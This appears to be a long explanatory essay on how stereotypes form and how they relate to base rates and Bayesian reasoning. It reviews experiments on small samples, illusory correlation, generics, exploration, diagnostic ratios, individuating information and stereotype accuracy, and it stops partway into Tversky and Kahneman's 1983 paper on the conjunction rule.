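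Kahneman returned to this version in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, where he suggested that people turn the accident figures into a story about reckless drivers and apply it to any driver who works for that company. A causal base rate is in effect a stereotype, which he described as a statement about a group that people accept, at least tentatively, as a fact about every member. The number of cabs a company owns does not readily lead to a stereotype, because it has no bearing on what the drivers are like.

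On this account, people readily use what they believe about the members of a group and tend to overlook how many members there are. This also fits Tom W., where the psychology students relied on their picture of a computer science student and not on the size of the field. However, the cab results do not establish Kahneman's claim that people apply the group's character to every member. Someone who answers 60% may think that all the company's drivers are reckless, or may only think that they have more accidents on average, which is the correct reading of the figures.

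## From a few members to the whole group: experiments from 1976 onwards

The people who judged Tom W. already had a picture of the typical computer science student. People often form such pictures from very few members of a group, perhaps two colleagues, a bad neighbour or someone in the news. How much a few members reveal about a group depends on how many there are, whether they are unusual and how much the group varies.

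### The law of small numbers

Under the law of large numbers, the share of a trait in a random sample tends to get closer to its share in the population as the sample grows. Tversky and Kahneman argued in *Belief in the Law of Small Numbers* (1971) that people expect even small samples to closely resemble the population.

Suppose 40% of a country's librarians are shy, and a visitor meets five of them at random.

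| Shy librarians among the five | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% |
| 1 | 25.9% |
| 2 | 34.6% |
| 3 | 23.0% |
| 4 | 7.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% |

Two shy librarians in a sample of five is the most likely result, but it occurs only about a third of the time. In 32% of samples, most of the librarians are shy, and a visitor who trusts such a sample will conclude that most of the country's librarians are shy. With a sample of fifty, the chance of a shy majority drops to 6%.

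Small samples can also make identical groups look different. If 40% of booksellers are shy too, and the visitor meets five of them, the two samples will differ by at least two shy people, or 40 percentage points, about a third of the time.

Tversky and Kahneman's evidence came from people who knew statistics. At two professional meetings, they asked 84 researchers to imagine that an experiment on 20 people had given a barely statistically significant result, and to estimate how likely it was that another 10 people, analysed separately, would also give a significant result. The median answer was 85%, when a reasonable one was about 48%, and only nine of the 84 answered between 40% and 60%. Later, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin offered participants money for accurate answers about coin flips, but the participants still overestimated how often short sequences would be evenly balanced.

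### Generalising from one person

A single case is the smallest possible sample, and it may also be a biased one. Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett tested whether people would allow for this in *Insensitivity to Sample Bias* (1980). Participants read an unflattering magazine article about a woman who had lived on welfare for many years. The researchers told some of them that such long stays were typical, and others that most people left welfare much sooner. Both groups had a worse opinion of welfare recipients than people who had not read the article, and being told whether the woman's case was typical made little difference.

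Participants who believed that the woman's years on welfare were unusual could still have thought her character typical. A second experiment is harder to explain this way. Participants watched an interview with a supposed prison guard who came across as either humane or brutal. Those who saw the humane guard thought better of prison guards in general than those who saw the brutal one, even when the researchers had described the guard as unlike the others.

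However, people generalise more from some cases than from others. George Quattrone and Edward Jones (1980) showed students at Princeton and Rutgers a film of a student making a simple choice, and told them that he attended one of the two universities. Participants then estimated how many students at that university would make the same choice. They generalised more from a student at the other university than from one at their own, but only when they had no strong expectations about the choice beforehand. Quattrone and Jones attributed this to people thinking that members of other groups are more alike than members of their own.

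Some of this difference could be reasonable. Suppose someone begins with no idea how common a trait is, and finds it in K of N randomly chosen members. A result from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the Rule of Succession, gives the best estimate of the trait's frequency:

estimate = (K + 1) ÷ (N + 2)

Before the first meeting, the estimated share of group members with the trait is 1/2, and meeting one member who has it raises the estimate to 2/3. Someone who has already met 18 members, nine of them with the trait, also starts from 1/2, but meeting one more who has it raises the estimate only to 11/21, or 52%. People usually know less about other groups than about their own, so one member of another group should change their estimate more. Quattrone and Jones's result does not show whether their participants generalized more than this difference in knowledge justifies.

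Nisbett and three colleagues found in 1983 that people generalize less from a single case when they know that the group varies. They asked participants to imagine exploring a little-known island. After learning that one sample of a new element conducted electricity, most participants believed that nearly all of the element would. After learning of one obese islander, they estimated that a much smaller share of the islanders were obese, because they knew that weight varies within a population. The participants who read about the welfare recipient presumably knew that people on welfare vary too, but the detailed story may have made them less likely to think of it.

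### Extreme members in memory

Someone who has met many members of a group must judge it from what they remember. Myron Rothbart and colleagues studied this in *From Individual to Group Impressions* (1978). They drew on Tversky and Kahneman's availability heuristic, judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

In one experiment, participants saw the heights of 50 men, ten of whom were over six feet tall. For some participants these ten were only slightly over six feet, and for others they were far taller. Those who had seen the far taller men later gave a higher estimate of how many had been over six feet. Similarly, when ten of 50 people had committed crimes, participants remembered more offenders if the crimes they were shown were serious than if they were minor.

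In another experiment, participants read a list of names paired with traits, in which some people appeared several times. With a short list, they judged the group by how many of its members were likeable, but with a long one they were influenced by how often they had read something unfavourable, even if it was about the same few people each time. So a person who appears in the news every week could affect a group's reputation almost as much as several people would.

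### Rare groups and rare behaviour

People can also see a difference between two groups when the evidence contains none. In David Hamilton and Robert Gifford's *Illusory Correlation in Interpersonal Perception* (1976), participants read 39 sentences, each describing something a member of Group A or Group B had done. Group A appeared twice as often, but the proportion of undesirable behaviour was the same in both groups. In *The Rationality of Illusory Correlation* (2019), Costello and Watts calculated what the participants' answers implied.

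| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Desirable behaviours | 18 | 9 |
| Undesirable behaviours | 8 | 4 |
| Actual share undesirable | 31% | 31% |
| Share implied by participants' answers | 34% | 44% |
| Share by the Rule of Succession | 32% | 33% |

Participants also rated Group B less favourably. In a second experiment, undesirable behaviour was more common than desirable behaviour, and participants rated Group B more favourably than Group A. Participants therefore linked the smaller group with the rarer behaviour, whether good or bad. Hamilton and Gifford thought that people notice and remember a rare behaviour by a member of a rare group because it is doubly distinctive. Outside the laboratory, most people meet members of minorities less often, and bad behaviour is less common than good, so minorities could get a bad reputation without behaving any worse.

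Other researchers have replicated the basic result many times. In *The moral foundations of illusory correlation*, for example, participants attributed more bad behaviour to the smaller group, though the effect was modest (r = .26). Eder, Fiedler and Hamm-Eder (2011) cite a 1990 meta-analysis in which Brian Mullen and Craig Johnson found a stronger effect when people had more to remember. It is less clear whether the effect lasts. *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* describes two studies from the same year, one in which it disappeared as people saw more cases and one in which it remained. Participants made repeated judgements in the first study but only a final one in the second, which may explain the difference.

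In *Illusory-Correlation Effects on Implicit and Explicit Evaluation*, Van Dessel, Ratliff and colleagues (2021) ran four large experiments and found that the effect was small. In the first two, which had about 3,000 participants in total, people who had read mostly good statements liked the larger group better by 0.28 and 0.20 standard deviations. When most statements were bad, this preference disappeared in one experiment and reversed slightly in the other. When asked to estimate how many statements had been good, participants thought the larger group had the lower share of good statements even when most statements were good, which does not fit the usual pattern. Van Dessel and colleagues suggest that some participants forgot to allow for the difference in group size when giving a number.

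They also used the Implicit Association Test, a timed sorting task meant to detect automatic preferences. Participants favoured the group they had read more about, whether the statements were mostly good or mostly bad, probably because it was more familiar. *Implicit and Explicit Illusory Correlation as a Function of Political Ideology* (Carraro and colleagues, 2014) had reported an illusory correlation on the same kind of test, but it used only mostly good behaviour, for which familiarity would give the same result.

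### Rival explanations

Klaus Fiedler argued in 1991 that ordinary forgetting is enough to produce the effect. People who can't remember the proportions give answers closer to 50%, especially for the smaller group, because they have learned less about it. A 2013 experiment, which Costello and Watts reanalyse, supports him. Participants read about four groups of different sizes, and the smallest had only two statements, both good. Their answers still implied that 38% of this group's behaviour was bad, which can't be due to striking bad behaviour by its members because participants had read about none.

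Costello and Watts go further and argue that the judgement is rational. The Rule of Succession, which estimates a proportion in a population from a sample, moves the estimate towards 50%, and moves it further when the sample is small. Someone with perfect memory should therefore think that bad behaviour is slightly more common in Group B. But the table shows that the rule justifies a difference of only about one percentage point, while participants' answers differed by ten, so the argument explains the direction of the error much better than its size. It also implies that illusory correlation and the law of small numbers are different mistakes, since someone who took both samples at face value would see no difference between the groups.

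Craig McGarty and colleagues proposed in 1993 that the two groups really do differ, because Group A has ten more good acts than bad ones and Group B has only five more. Participants assume that the labels A and B must mean something, so they look for a difference and exaggerate this one, much as Tajfel's participants did with the lines.

Sherman, Kruschke and colleagues (2009), in *Attentional Processes in Stereotype Formation*, combine this idea with Hamilton and Gifford's. They start from a 1988 experiment in which participants learned to diagnose two invented diseases, one three times as common as the other. The diseases shared one symptom, and each had one of its own. When a patient had both of the distinguishing symptoms, people tended to diagnose the rare disease, although the base rate favoured the common one. Sherman and colleagues think that people learn about the common category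 first and then concentrate on what sets the rare one apart. They think that people likewise learn first that Group A is mostly good, and then concentrate on Group B's bad behaviour because it distinguishes the group. This is close to the idea that people picture a group by its diagnostic traits, though here the trait is no more common in Group B than in Group A.

More recent evidence counts against the original explanation. In *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability in pseudocontingencies*, people on average linked the common group with the common behaviour and the rare group with the rare one, simply because of how common each was. They did so in all conditions, whereas the original explanation, based on distinctive combinations, would predict differences between conditions. Individuals varied considerably in how much they relied on this method. Sherman and colleagues point out that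 every major explanation has some experimental support, so the effect probably has more than one cause.

### Sentences that do not say how many

People also learn about groups from what others say. "Ticks carry Lyme disease" sounds true, although most ticks do not carry it. Linguists use the term "generics" for such sentences, which generalise about a kind without specifying how many members have the trait.

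Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman (2010) tested how people use generics such as "Lorches have purple feathers". They invented the animals so that participants had no prior knowledge of them. Some participants learned what percentage of lorches had purple feathers and judged whether the sentence was true. Others read only the sentence and estimated the percentage. People often accepted the sentence even when just 10% or 30% of lorches had purple feathers, but those who read only the sentence estimated that nearly all of them did. A belief can therefore become exaggerated as it passes from one person to another, even if nobody lies. Participants were also more willing to accept a generic if the trait was dangerous or distinctive.

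The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie thinks generics express a basic way of generalising, which young children use before they master words such as "most". In her account, people generalise a striking trait, particularly a dangerous one, from few examples if they think other members of the kind are disposed to have it too. This is useful with ticks and sharks, but in *The Original Sin of Cognition* (2017) she argues that it also leads to prejudice, because people who think that members of a social group share a hidden nature will attribute the violence of a few to all of them. She suggests avoiding nouns that label people as a kind.

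One objection is that the theory relies too much on which sentences people accept. Rachel Sterken argued in 2015 that speakers may be mistaken when they accept some generics about striking traits. If so, their acceptance is evidence of a bias, not of what the sentences mean.

The special rule for striking traits may also be unnecessary. In *The Language of Generalization* (2019), Michael Henry Tessler and Noah Goodman propose that a generic means only that the trait's frequency is above some vague threshold, which listeners work out from what they know about other kinds. Almost no other animals carry Lyme disease, so "Ticks carry Lyme disease" can be true even if only a small percentage of ticks do. People expect that if any members of a species have purple feathers, most do, so they infer a high percentage from a generic about feather color. On this view, a generic will mislead listeners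 mainly when they know little about how the trait is distributed. Ariel Cohen had already suggested that some generics are comparative. "Dutchmen are good sailors" can be true if the Dutch are more likely than other people to be good sailors, even if few of them sail. Such a trait is diagnostic by definition, and a listener who thinks the sentence means that most Dutch people are good sailors makes the same mistake as someone who expects an Irish person to have red hair.

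Jennifer Saul doubts that generics are especially harmful or that avoiding them would help much, since people can spread the same prejudice in other words. The experiment with lorches does not settle this, because people usually already have beliefs about the social groups they hear about.

### A model of exemplars

Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in representation*, describe mathematically how one member could affect the way people see all the others. Their concern was with distorted data in machine learning, but they took the idea from psychological theories in which people represent a group by particular individuals, or exemplars. Each member has a score on one or more traits, and an observer sees that score as closer to the exemplar's than it is:

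perceived score = (1 − α) × actual score + α × exemplar's score

If α is 0, the observer sees everyone accurately, and if it is 1, everyone looks just like the exemplar. Suppose five librarians score 20, 30, 40, 50 and 90 for shyness, and the one who scores 90 is the exemplar. With α at 0.5, the observer sees scores of 55, 60, 65, 70 and 90. The average rises from 46 to 68, and the gap between the shyest and the least shy librarian falls from 70 to 35, so the group seems more extreme and more uniform than it is. The distortion can also apply to some traits and not others, so an observer might misjudge how shy the librarians are but not how tall.

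The model does not determine who becomes the exemplar. Rothbart's experiments suggest it will often be an extreme member, and Hamill's suggest it could be anyone with a memorable story. Bordalo and colleagues instead propose that people exaggerate traits that are more common in the group than in a comparison group. Abbasi and colleagues worked out the consequences for classification and other statistical methods, but did not test whether people perceive groups this way.

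### False stereotypes from sensible choices

In all these accounts, people receive evidence and then remember or interpret it badly. But people also choose whom to deal with, which affects what they learn. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) showed that such choices can produce false stereotypes even if a person draws the right conclusion from every meeting.

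Their model has four groups, and each member helps with a probability of 90%. A simulated person who doesn't know this approaches someone from one group in each of 40 rounds, trying to get as much help as possible. The person starts with an estimate of 50% for every group and updates it by the Rule of Succession, to 67% after one success and 75% after two. In each round, the person chooses a group with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. A group whose members help early therefore gets more visits, and the person's estimate for it approaches 90%, while the estimates for the less visited groups stay too low.

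Bai and colleagues then had people play the same game in an imaginary place called Toma City, for a cent each time someone helped. Some participants chose whom to ask, while others met ten people from each group in random order. Afterwards, they estimated how often out of 100 each group would help. These are the averages, with each participant's groups ranked from best to worst:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
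|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings when participants chose | 22 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Estimates when participants chose | 86 | 67 | 57 | 42 |
| Estimates after random meetings | 93 | 88 | 83 | 76 |

Ranking the groups first will create some gap by chance, so the important comparison is between the gap of 44 points for those who chose and 17 for those who did not. In a second experiment, with 2,005 people, the difference was much smaller, with gaps of 32 and 22 points. Some participants in that experiment only watched a record of another person's choices and results, and they saw at least as large a difference between the groups. The selective sample therefore seems to be responsible, rather than the feeling of being in control.

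The result depends partly on the low starting estimate. Someone who expected most strangers to help would have less to correct and would underestimate the neglected groups less. The simulated person also has only a rough estimate for these groups, based on very few meetings, rather than a firm belief. That estimate becomes a stereotype if the person forgets how little evidence there was, which is the mistake Tversky and Kahneman described in 1971.

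The model also does not easily explain why people share stereotypes. Luck in the first few meetings determines which group a person favours, so different people should favour different groups, but Katz and Braly's students largely agreed. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they explain only individual beliefs.

Bai, Griffiths and Fiske (2025) later extended the idea to hiring in *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*. Participants recommended members of the four groups for 20 kinds of job, and every group was again equally good at all of them. People who had success with a group in one job tended to choose it for similar jobs, and some came to see one group as competent but untrustworthy and another as trustworthy but incompetent. In a further experiment with 807 people, the researchers paid a bonus for diverse hiring, made groups unavailable at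 random or lowered the success rate for everyone. Each change led participants to try more groups and see less difference between them, although their beliefs changed less than their choices.

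## Stereotypes tested as base rates: 1978 to 2025

Base-rate neglect can make people rely more or less on a stereotype, depending on whether they are inferring a person's group from their traits or their traits from their group. In the Tom W. experiment, the base rate was the size of each field and the stereotype supplied the likelihood, so participants who neglected the base rate relied more on the stereotype.

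Often, though, people know someone's group and want to predict a trait. For example, an interviewer can see that an applicant is a woman and wonders whether she is assertive. Here the stereotype, a belief about how common assertiveness is among women, is the base rate, so neglecting the base rate means ignoring the stereotype and judging the applicant only by what she does.

Suppose that shy people are three times as likely as others to leave a party early, whatever their job. The librarians and farmers from the first table then come out like this:

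| | Chance of shyness from occupation alone | Chance after the person leaves early |
|---|---|---|
| Librarian | 40% | 67% |
| Farmer | 10% | 25% |

Someone who ignored occupation and started from even odds would put both people at 75%. Stronger evidence narrows the gap but does not close it. If the behaviour were thirty times as likely from a shy person, the figures would be 95% and 77%. By Bayes' rule, judging the two people alike is a mistake, although many people would think it fairer.

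### The diagnostic ratio

In 1978 the psychologists McCauley and Stitt proposed treating a stereotype as a prediction of this kind and measuring it with a diagnostic ratio:

diagnostic ratio = share of the group with the trait ÷ share of all people with the trait

Among the 420 people in the librarian table, 40% of librarians and 11.4% of everyone are shy, a ratio of 3.5. This is slightly lower than the likelihood ratio of 4 because "everyone" includes the librarians. A trait with a ratio above 1 is part of the stereotype, even if most members of the group lack it. A trait that nearly everybody has, such as owning shoes, has a ratio of about 1 and is left out of the stereotype.

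Bayes' rule lets us calculate the same ratio from librarians' share of shy people. Librarians are 16.7% of shy people and 4.8% of all people, and dividing the first figure by the second again gives 3.5. The ratio has a maximum because a group can't make up more than 100% of the people with a trait. For women, who are about half of humanity, the maximum is about 2, while for librarians it is about 21. A ratio of 1.5 therefore means more for a large group than for a small one.

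McCauley and Stitt used the ratio to study American beliefs about Germans and also checked whether those beliefs were consistent with one another. *Testing Impression Formation from a Bayesian Perspective* (Solanki, 2024) lists the four questions they asked about each trait. The answers below are invented.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What percentage of Germans are industrious? | 60% |
| What percentage of all the world's people are industrious? | 50% |
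| What percentage of industrious people are German? | 2% |
| What percentage of the world's people are German? | 1.5% |

By Bayes' rule, the last three answers imply that 50 × 2 ÷ 1.5, or 67%, of Germans are industrious. The direct answer was 60%, so this person is fairly consistent. Across the traits, McCauley and Stitt found a correlation of .91 between the direct answers and the calculated ones.

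Solanki and Joseph Cesario repeated the test in 2024 with eight groups, among them women, lawyers and Black people. Their three studies had 2,652 participants, and the correlations were .80, .78 and .79. Average diagnostic ratios were between 1.13 and 1.20 for traits that belonged to the stereotype and between 0.77 and 0.87 for other traits.

These correlations are weaker evidence of Bayesian reasoning than they look. They are based on average answers, in which many individual errors cancel out, and they would be just as high if every direct answer were twice the calculated one. Some correlation is also to be expected because someone who thinks a trait is common everywhere will give high percentages both for Germans and for the world, and the percentage for the world is used in the calculation. When the group is small, a slight change in one answer can greatly change the result. If the person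 in the example had answered 4% instead of 2% to the third question, the calculated share of Germans who are industrious would be an impossible 133%. The test also measures only consistency, so a person whose beliefs about Germans were entirely false could pass it.

People may also misreport their beliefs. In the first of the 2024 studies, participants gave Black people ratios above 1 for every favourable trait and below 1 for every unfavourable one, whether or not earlier research had found that trait in the stereotype. Solanki and Cesario suspected that participants were trying not to seem prejudiced, but their scores on a questionnaire about that motive did not predict their answers.

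Mulwa and Triki (2025), in *Stereotyping as Bayesian Inference among Black Adults in the U.S*, tested 870 Black American adults and found much weaker agreement with Bayes' rule. They pointed out that most earlier participants had been White undergraduates judging minorities, and they added stereotypes about White people and police officers. The correlation was .34, compared with the .64 they calculated for the 2024 work. That .64 is lower than the figures of about .79 above, presumably because it was calculated differently. Since Mulwa and Triki changed both the participants and some of the stereotypes, it is not yet clear which change lowered the correlation.

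### One assertive act

People may hold consistent beliefs about a group without using them to judge a member. Anne Locksley and three colleagues studied this in 1980 by asking people how likely a particular man or woman was to be assertive. One group knew only the person's sex. A second group also read about something the person had done that was irrelevant to assertiveness, and a third also read about relevant behaviour, such as complaining to a store manager. The first two groups thought men were more likely to be assertive than women, but this difference disappeared in the third group, which had read about just one relevant act.

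Locksley and colleagues reported a similar result in 1982 for a less familiar distinction, between people active at night and people active by day. They saw these results as instances of the base-rate fallacy. People used a stereotype when they had nothing else, but a single piece of information about the individual was enough to make them drop it. If so, the same neglect of base rates that led people to overuse a stereotype with Tom W. led them to drop one here.

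Kenneth Rasinski, Jennifer Crocker and Reid Hastie objected in 1985 that equal ratings do not prove neglect. Suppose that a participant thinks 60% of men and 40% of women are assertive, and that complaining to a manager is more telling in a woman because fewer unassertive women would do it:

| | Odds before | Likelihood ratio of the complaint | Odds after | Chance of being assertive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
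| Man | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 75% |
| Woman | 0.67 | 4.5 | 3 | 75% |

This participant has used the stereotype correctly and still gives the same answer for men and women. To find out whether people reason this way, Rasinski and colleagues repeated the experiment and measured each participant's own beliefs about how common assertiveness was and how much each act revealed. Participants again rated men and women equally after a relevant act, and they did consider the behaviour more revealing in women. But they changed their minds less than Bayes' rule required. Psychologists had reported this excessive caution in the 1960s, and it is the opposite of base-rate neglect. Solanki adds that the criticism of Locksley and colleagues was a little unfair, since they had asked participants for their own estimates in one experiment.

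In 1988, Joachim Krueger and Myron Rothbart varied the strength of the evidence about a person. Participants learned that a construction worker or a housewife had bought a bestseller, complained about a product or beaten a child, and then judged how aggressive that person was. *Stereotype (In)Accuracy in Perceptions of Groups and Individuals*, a review by Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein (2015), cites the experiment as evidence that people stereotype less as the individuating information becomes more informative. Bayes' rule predicts that pattern, so explaining it does not require a separate rule for switching the stereotype off.

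The pattern does not always appear. In one experiment reported in *In Search of Gender Bias in Evaluations and Trait Inferences*, giving participants less informative details about a person did not increase the influence of that person's gender, though it should have if people weigh each kind of evidence by its value. Gender had only a weak effect on the evaluations, but participants still used gender stereotypes in their judgements. A small difference between the ratings of men and women is therefore poor evidence that raters ignored gender.

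Solanki argues that the opposition between stereotypes and individual facts is partly an artefact of how psychologists set up their studies. For someone whose group and behaviour are both known, Bayes' rule can be written as:

P(trait | group and behaviour) = P(trait | group) × P(behaviour | trait and group) ÷ P(behaviour | group)

The group comes first here, so it supplies the base rate. Starting instead from the share of people with the trait among everyone who behaves this way, and then updating on the group, gives the same answer. Mathematically, the stereotype doesn't have to be the starting point, although people may well notice someone's sex or race before they see the person do anything.

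Solanki tested the combined formula in two experiments with 1,130 students. In the first, participants learned only a person's group. In the second, they also learned about the person's behaviour. For example, they learned that Tom was Asian and had got an A in mathematics, and judged how likely he was to be smart. Judgements agreed with Bayes' rule better when participants had both kinds of information. This result fits poorly with the idea that people can only handle one kind at a time, though the experiments shared most of the weaknesses of the correlational method described above.

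### A network in place of a formula

In 1996, Ziva Kunda and Paul Thagard offered an alternative to earlier theories by Marilynn Brewer, and by Susan Fiske and Steven Neuberg. In those theories, people start with a category and consider individual details only if they are motivated to or if the person doesn't fit the category. *Making Sense of People* (Thagard and Kunda, 1997) explains why they thought people instead use all the information at once and settle on the most coherent impression.

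Their model is a network in which each stereotype, trait and act is a node. Positive links join nodes that go together, and negative links join nodes that conflict. Nodes for what the observer has seen receive strong activation, which spreads along the links, raising some nodes and suppressing others until the values stop changing. The observer accepts the ideas whose nodes end above a threshold. In effect, this is a search for the set of beliefs that satisfies the greatest total weight of links. A positive link is satisfied when the observer accepts both ideas or rejects both, and a negative link when the observer accepts only one.

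An experiment from 1980 found that people interpreted a push as violent when a Black person did it and as playful when a White person did. The table uses invented weights to show how the model explains this. Each cell gives the weight that an interpretation satisfies.

| Link | Weight | Violent push by an aggressive person | Playful shove by an unaggressive person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group goes with aggressive | 2 | 2 | 0 |
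| Aggressive goes with violent push | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pushing goes with violent push | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pushing goes with playful shove | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Violent push conflicts with playful shove | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Aggressive conflicts with playful shove | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 7 |

For a group that the observer does not associate with aggression, the first row disappears and the interpretations tie at 7. The stereotype thus changes what the observer thinks happened. In Bayes' rule, by contrast, the behaviour is a fixed fact. A psychologist who tells participants that someone "pushed" someone may not realise that the participants understood the word in different ways.

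The model also explains a result that Locksley's experiments could not reveal. Kunda and two colleagues described to participants either a construction worker or an accountant who had not reacted to an insult. Participants rated the two as equally unaggressive but still thought the construction worker more likely to punch someone or curse. Thagard and Kunda explain that the behaviour cancelled the link to aggression, but participants still saw the construction worker as working class and associated working-class people with punching and cursing. An experiment that measures only trait ratings can therefore miss a stereotype that still affects what people expect someone to do.

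Thagard and Kunda's program reproduced most of the known findings on stereotypes and individuating information. But they knew those findings beforehand and had to choose the links, so a good fit is less impressive than a successful prediction would be. They intended the model only for quick, relatively automatic impressions, and it does not explain where the associations come from.

Kunda and Thagard also pooled the existing experiments. According to Rubinstein and Jussim (2025), highly relevant individuating information had an average effect of r = .71 on judgements. The effect of the person's category was r = .25, even when participants knew nothing else about the person. Squared, these correlations account for about 50% and 6% of the variation in judgements. Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein put the average effect of stereotypes across studies generally at no more than .10.

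These numbers depend on what the researchers chose to compare and are not fixed weights in people's minds. Beating a child and buying a book differ enormously in what they reveal about aggression, while people may think men and women differ only slightly in assertiveness, so the behaviour would have the larger effect even if people reasoned as perfect Bayesians. The figures do refute the claim that stereotypes generally make people ignore information about individuals, but they don't show whether people give the stereotype too much weight or too little.

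Automatic associations are harder to change. Rubinstein and Jussim reviewed studies that mostly used the Implicit Association Test, the timed sorting task, to measure how people associated particular individuals with stereotyped traits. In several studies, a description that contradicted the stereotype reversed the usual association, such as that between a White person and intelligence. In others, the description only weakened the association. Such descriptions had little or no effect on whether people automatically liked one individual more than the other.

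### How accurate are stereotypes?

If stereotypes are base rates, using them improves predictions only when they are roughly right. The social psychologist Lee Jussim has argued for years that they often are, and that his colleagues declared them false without checking. Researchers test a stereotype's accuracy by asking people what they believe about a group and comparing their answers with a suitable standard, such as census data. Different methods of comparison may give conflicting results.

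Suppose that 15%, 20% and 25% of the members of three groups have a degree. One person guesses 25%, 20% and 15%, and another guesses 45%, 60% and 75%. The first person's guesses have discrepancies of at most 10 percentage points, but they put the groups in reverse order, so their correlation with the true percentages is −1. The second person's guesses follow the pattern across groups, with a correlation of 1, although every guess is at least 30 points too high and the differences between the groups are three times too large.

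Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein call a belief accurate if it is within 10 percentage points or a quarter of a standard deviation of the truth, and inaccurate if it is more than twice as far off. For correlations, they count .40 or above as accurate and anything below .25 as inaccurate. They also separate shared stereotypes, which are the average belief of a whole sample, from those of individuals. For studies with a well-matched standard of comparison, they report how many of the correlations exceeded .50:

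| Stereotypes about | Shared beliefs | Individuals' beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 95% | 18% |
| Gender | 94% | 58% |
| Political affiliation | 100% | 33% |
| National character | 43% | no data |
| Other groups | 96% | 63% |

For race and gender stereotypes in the United States and Canada, Jussim and colleagues give average accuracy correlations of at least .70 for shared beliefs and above .40 for individuals' beliefs. By comparison, only about 5% of all effects in social psychology exceed .50.

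The difference between the columns matters because an employer who meets an applicant uses one person's stereotype, not a crowd's average. For race, fewer than a fifth of the individual correlations were above .50. Averaging a hundred people's guesses cancels errors that go in opposite directions, which is why a crowd often does well at guessing the weight of an ox.

High correlations are also compatible with the theory that people exaggerate real differences, because exaggeration leaves the pattern intact, as it did for the person who guessed 45%, 60% and 75%. Discrepancies are a better test of the theory, and they give it less support. Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein found 34 studies of racial, ethnic and gender stereotypes. Among the studies that measured discrepancies, accurate beliefs made up at least half of the shared beliefs in some and were the largest category in the rest. When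 people were wrong, they underestimated the differences between groups more often than they overestimated them.

Political stereotypes do fit the older view that stereotypes exaggerate a kernel of truth. Americans know which way Democrats and Republicans differ but typically overstate the gap by half a standard deviation or more, and strong partisans overstate it most. Jussim and colleagues suggest that hostility between groups may cause exaggeration, and that people who care about equality may understate differences. Few studies have tested either idea directly.

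Beliefs about national character agree poorly with personality questionnaires that people in each country fill in about themselves. This may be partly a flaw in the questionnaires, because people probably compare themselves with their compatriots. A punctual person in a very punctual country might report being average. One study that used behaviour as the standard found that national stereotypes were highly accurate. Measured accuracy therefore depends on the standard, and many of the traits in stereotypes, such as being cunning or warm, have no obvious standard.

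A belief can also be accurate about a group but mislead people about its members. Jussim and colleagues reply that a belief about averages should be tested against averages. A warm day in Juneau does not refute the claim that Alaska is colder than Massachusetts. Whether the belief improves judgements of individuals is a separate question. Only a handful of studies have tested this, and most found that it does. In one, students predicted the habits of residents of a "hippie" and a "preppy" student house more accurately when their predictions followed the stereotype. But relying on stereotypes can make people less accurate about those who don't fit them. In a 2013 study in which people guessed whether men were gay, conservatives relied more on stereotypes and did better with men who fitted them, while liberals did better with men who did not.

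The psychologists Bian and Cimpian think the whole debate is about the wrong kind of belief. People may hold statistical beliefs about a group, such as that one in three members has some trait, or generic beliefs with no number attached, such as that ticks carry Lyme disease. Imperfect Cognitions' *The Cognitive Structure of Social Stereotypes* (2017) describes a project on which of these make up stereotypes. Bian and Cimpian argue that stereotypes that are mainly generic are probably not very accurate, because people accept generic statements with little regard for how many members have the trait. Statistical stereotypes, they argue, may be accurate but have less influence than generic ones on how people judge one another.

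Jussim, in *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, replies that nobody has measured what proportion of stereotypes are generic. He accuses Bian and Cimpian of inferring inaccuracy from a mental process that might cause it, without comparing anyone's beliefs with the facts. Someone can agree that Alaska is cold without thinking that every day there is freezing. He adds that if people had no statistical grasp of groups, their estimates would be unrelated to the real figures, but the two are related.

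That last point is a good reply to the claim that people have only generic beliefs, but it does not answer the claim about influence. The accuracy studies measure what percentages people can work out when asked. A person might correctly estimate that 10% of the Irish have red hair and still picture a redhead on hearing that an Irish colleague is about to arrive. Jussim says he would change his mind if most of the next fifty studies went against him, but fifty more surveys of percentages would leave this possibility open. Testing it would require measuring both kinds of belief in the same people and seeing which better predicts how they judge a stranger.

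## Extensional and intuitive judgement: the 1983 paper and its critics

People's picture of a group can conflict with what they know about its numbers. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) traced such conflicts to two kinds of judgement. In extensional judgement, people treat an event as a set of possibilities, so they never judge a part to be more probable than the whole. In intuitive judgement, they rely on impressions such as resemblance, which can lead them to break that rule. Tversky and Kahneman tested more than 3,000 people on dozens of problems, and psychologists have argued ever since about one involving a woman called Linda.

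### Parts and wholes

The extension of an event is the set of possibilities in which it happens. According to the extension rule, if A includes B, then B cannot be more probable than A. The conjunction rule applies this to combinations:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Every feminist bank teller in a town is also a bank teller, so feminist bank tellers can't outnumber bank tellers. Algebra gives the same result. If A is being a feminist and B is being a bank teller, P(A and B) equals P(B) multiplied by P(A given B). Because P(A given B) is at most 1, P(A and B) can't exceed P(B). The rule holds whether or not the two traits are related, and applying it requires no exact figures.

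Resemblance depends on which features two things share and which they don't. Adding eyebrows to a sketched face makes it look more like another face that has eyebrows. Similarly, adding a detail to a category can make a person resemble it more, even though fewer people belong to the narrower category.

### The Hollywood actress

Representative outcomes are usually also common, as warm, sunny days are in summer. But Tversky and Kahneman found cases where the more representative of two outcomes is the less common one. They asked 105 Stanford students which was more representative of a female Stanford student, weighing between 124 and 125 pounds or weighing more than 135, and 68% chose the one-pound range. Of another 102 students, 78% said that more of these women weighed over 135 pounds than between 124 and 125. The narrow range is near the middle of the distribution, so it describes a typical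 student well, but few students fall within it.

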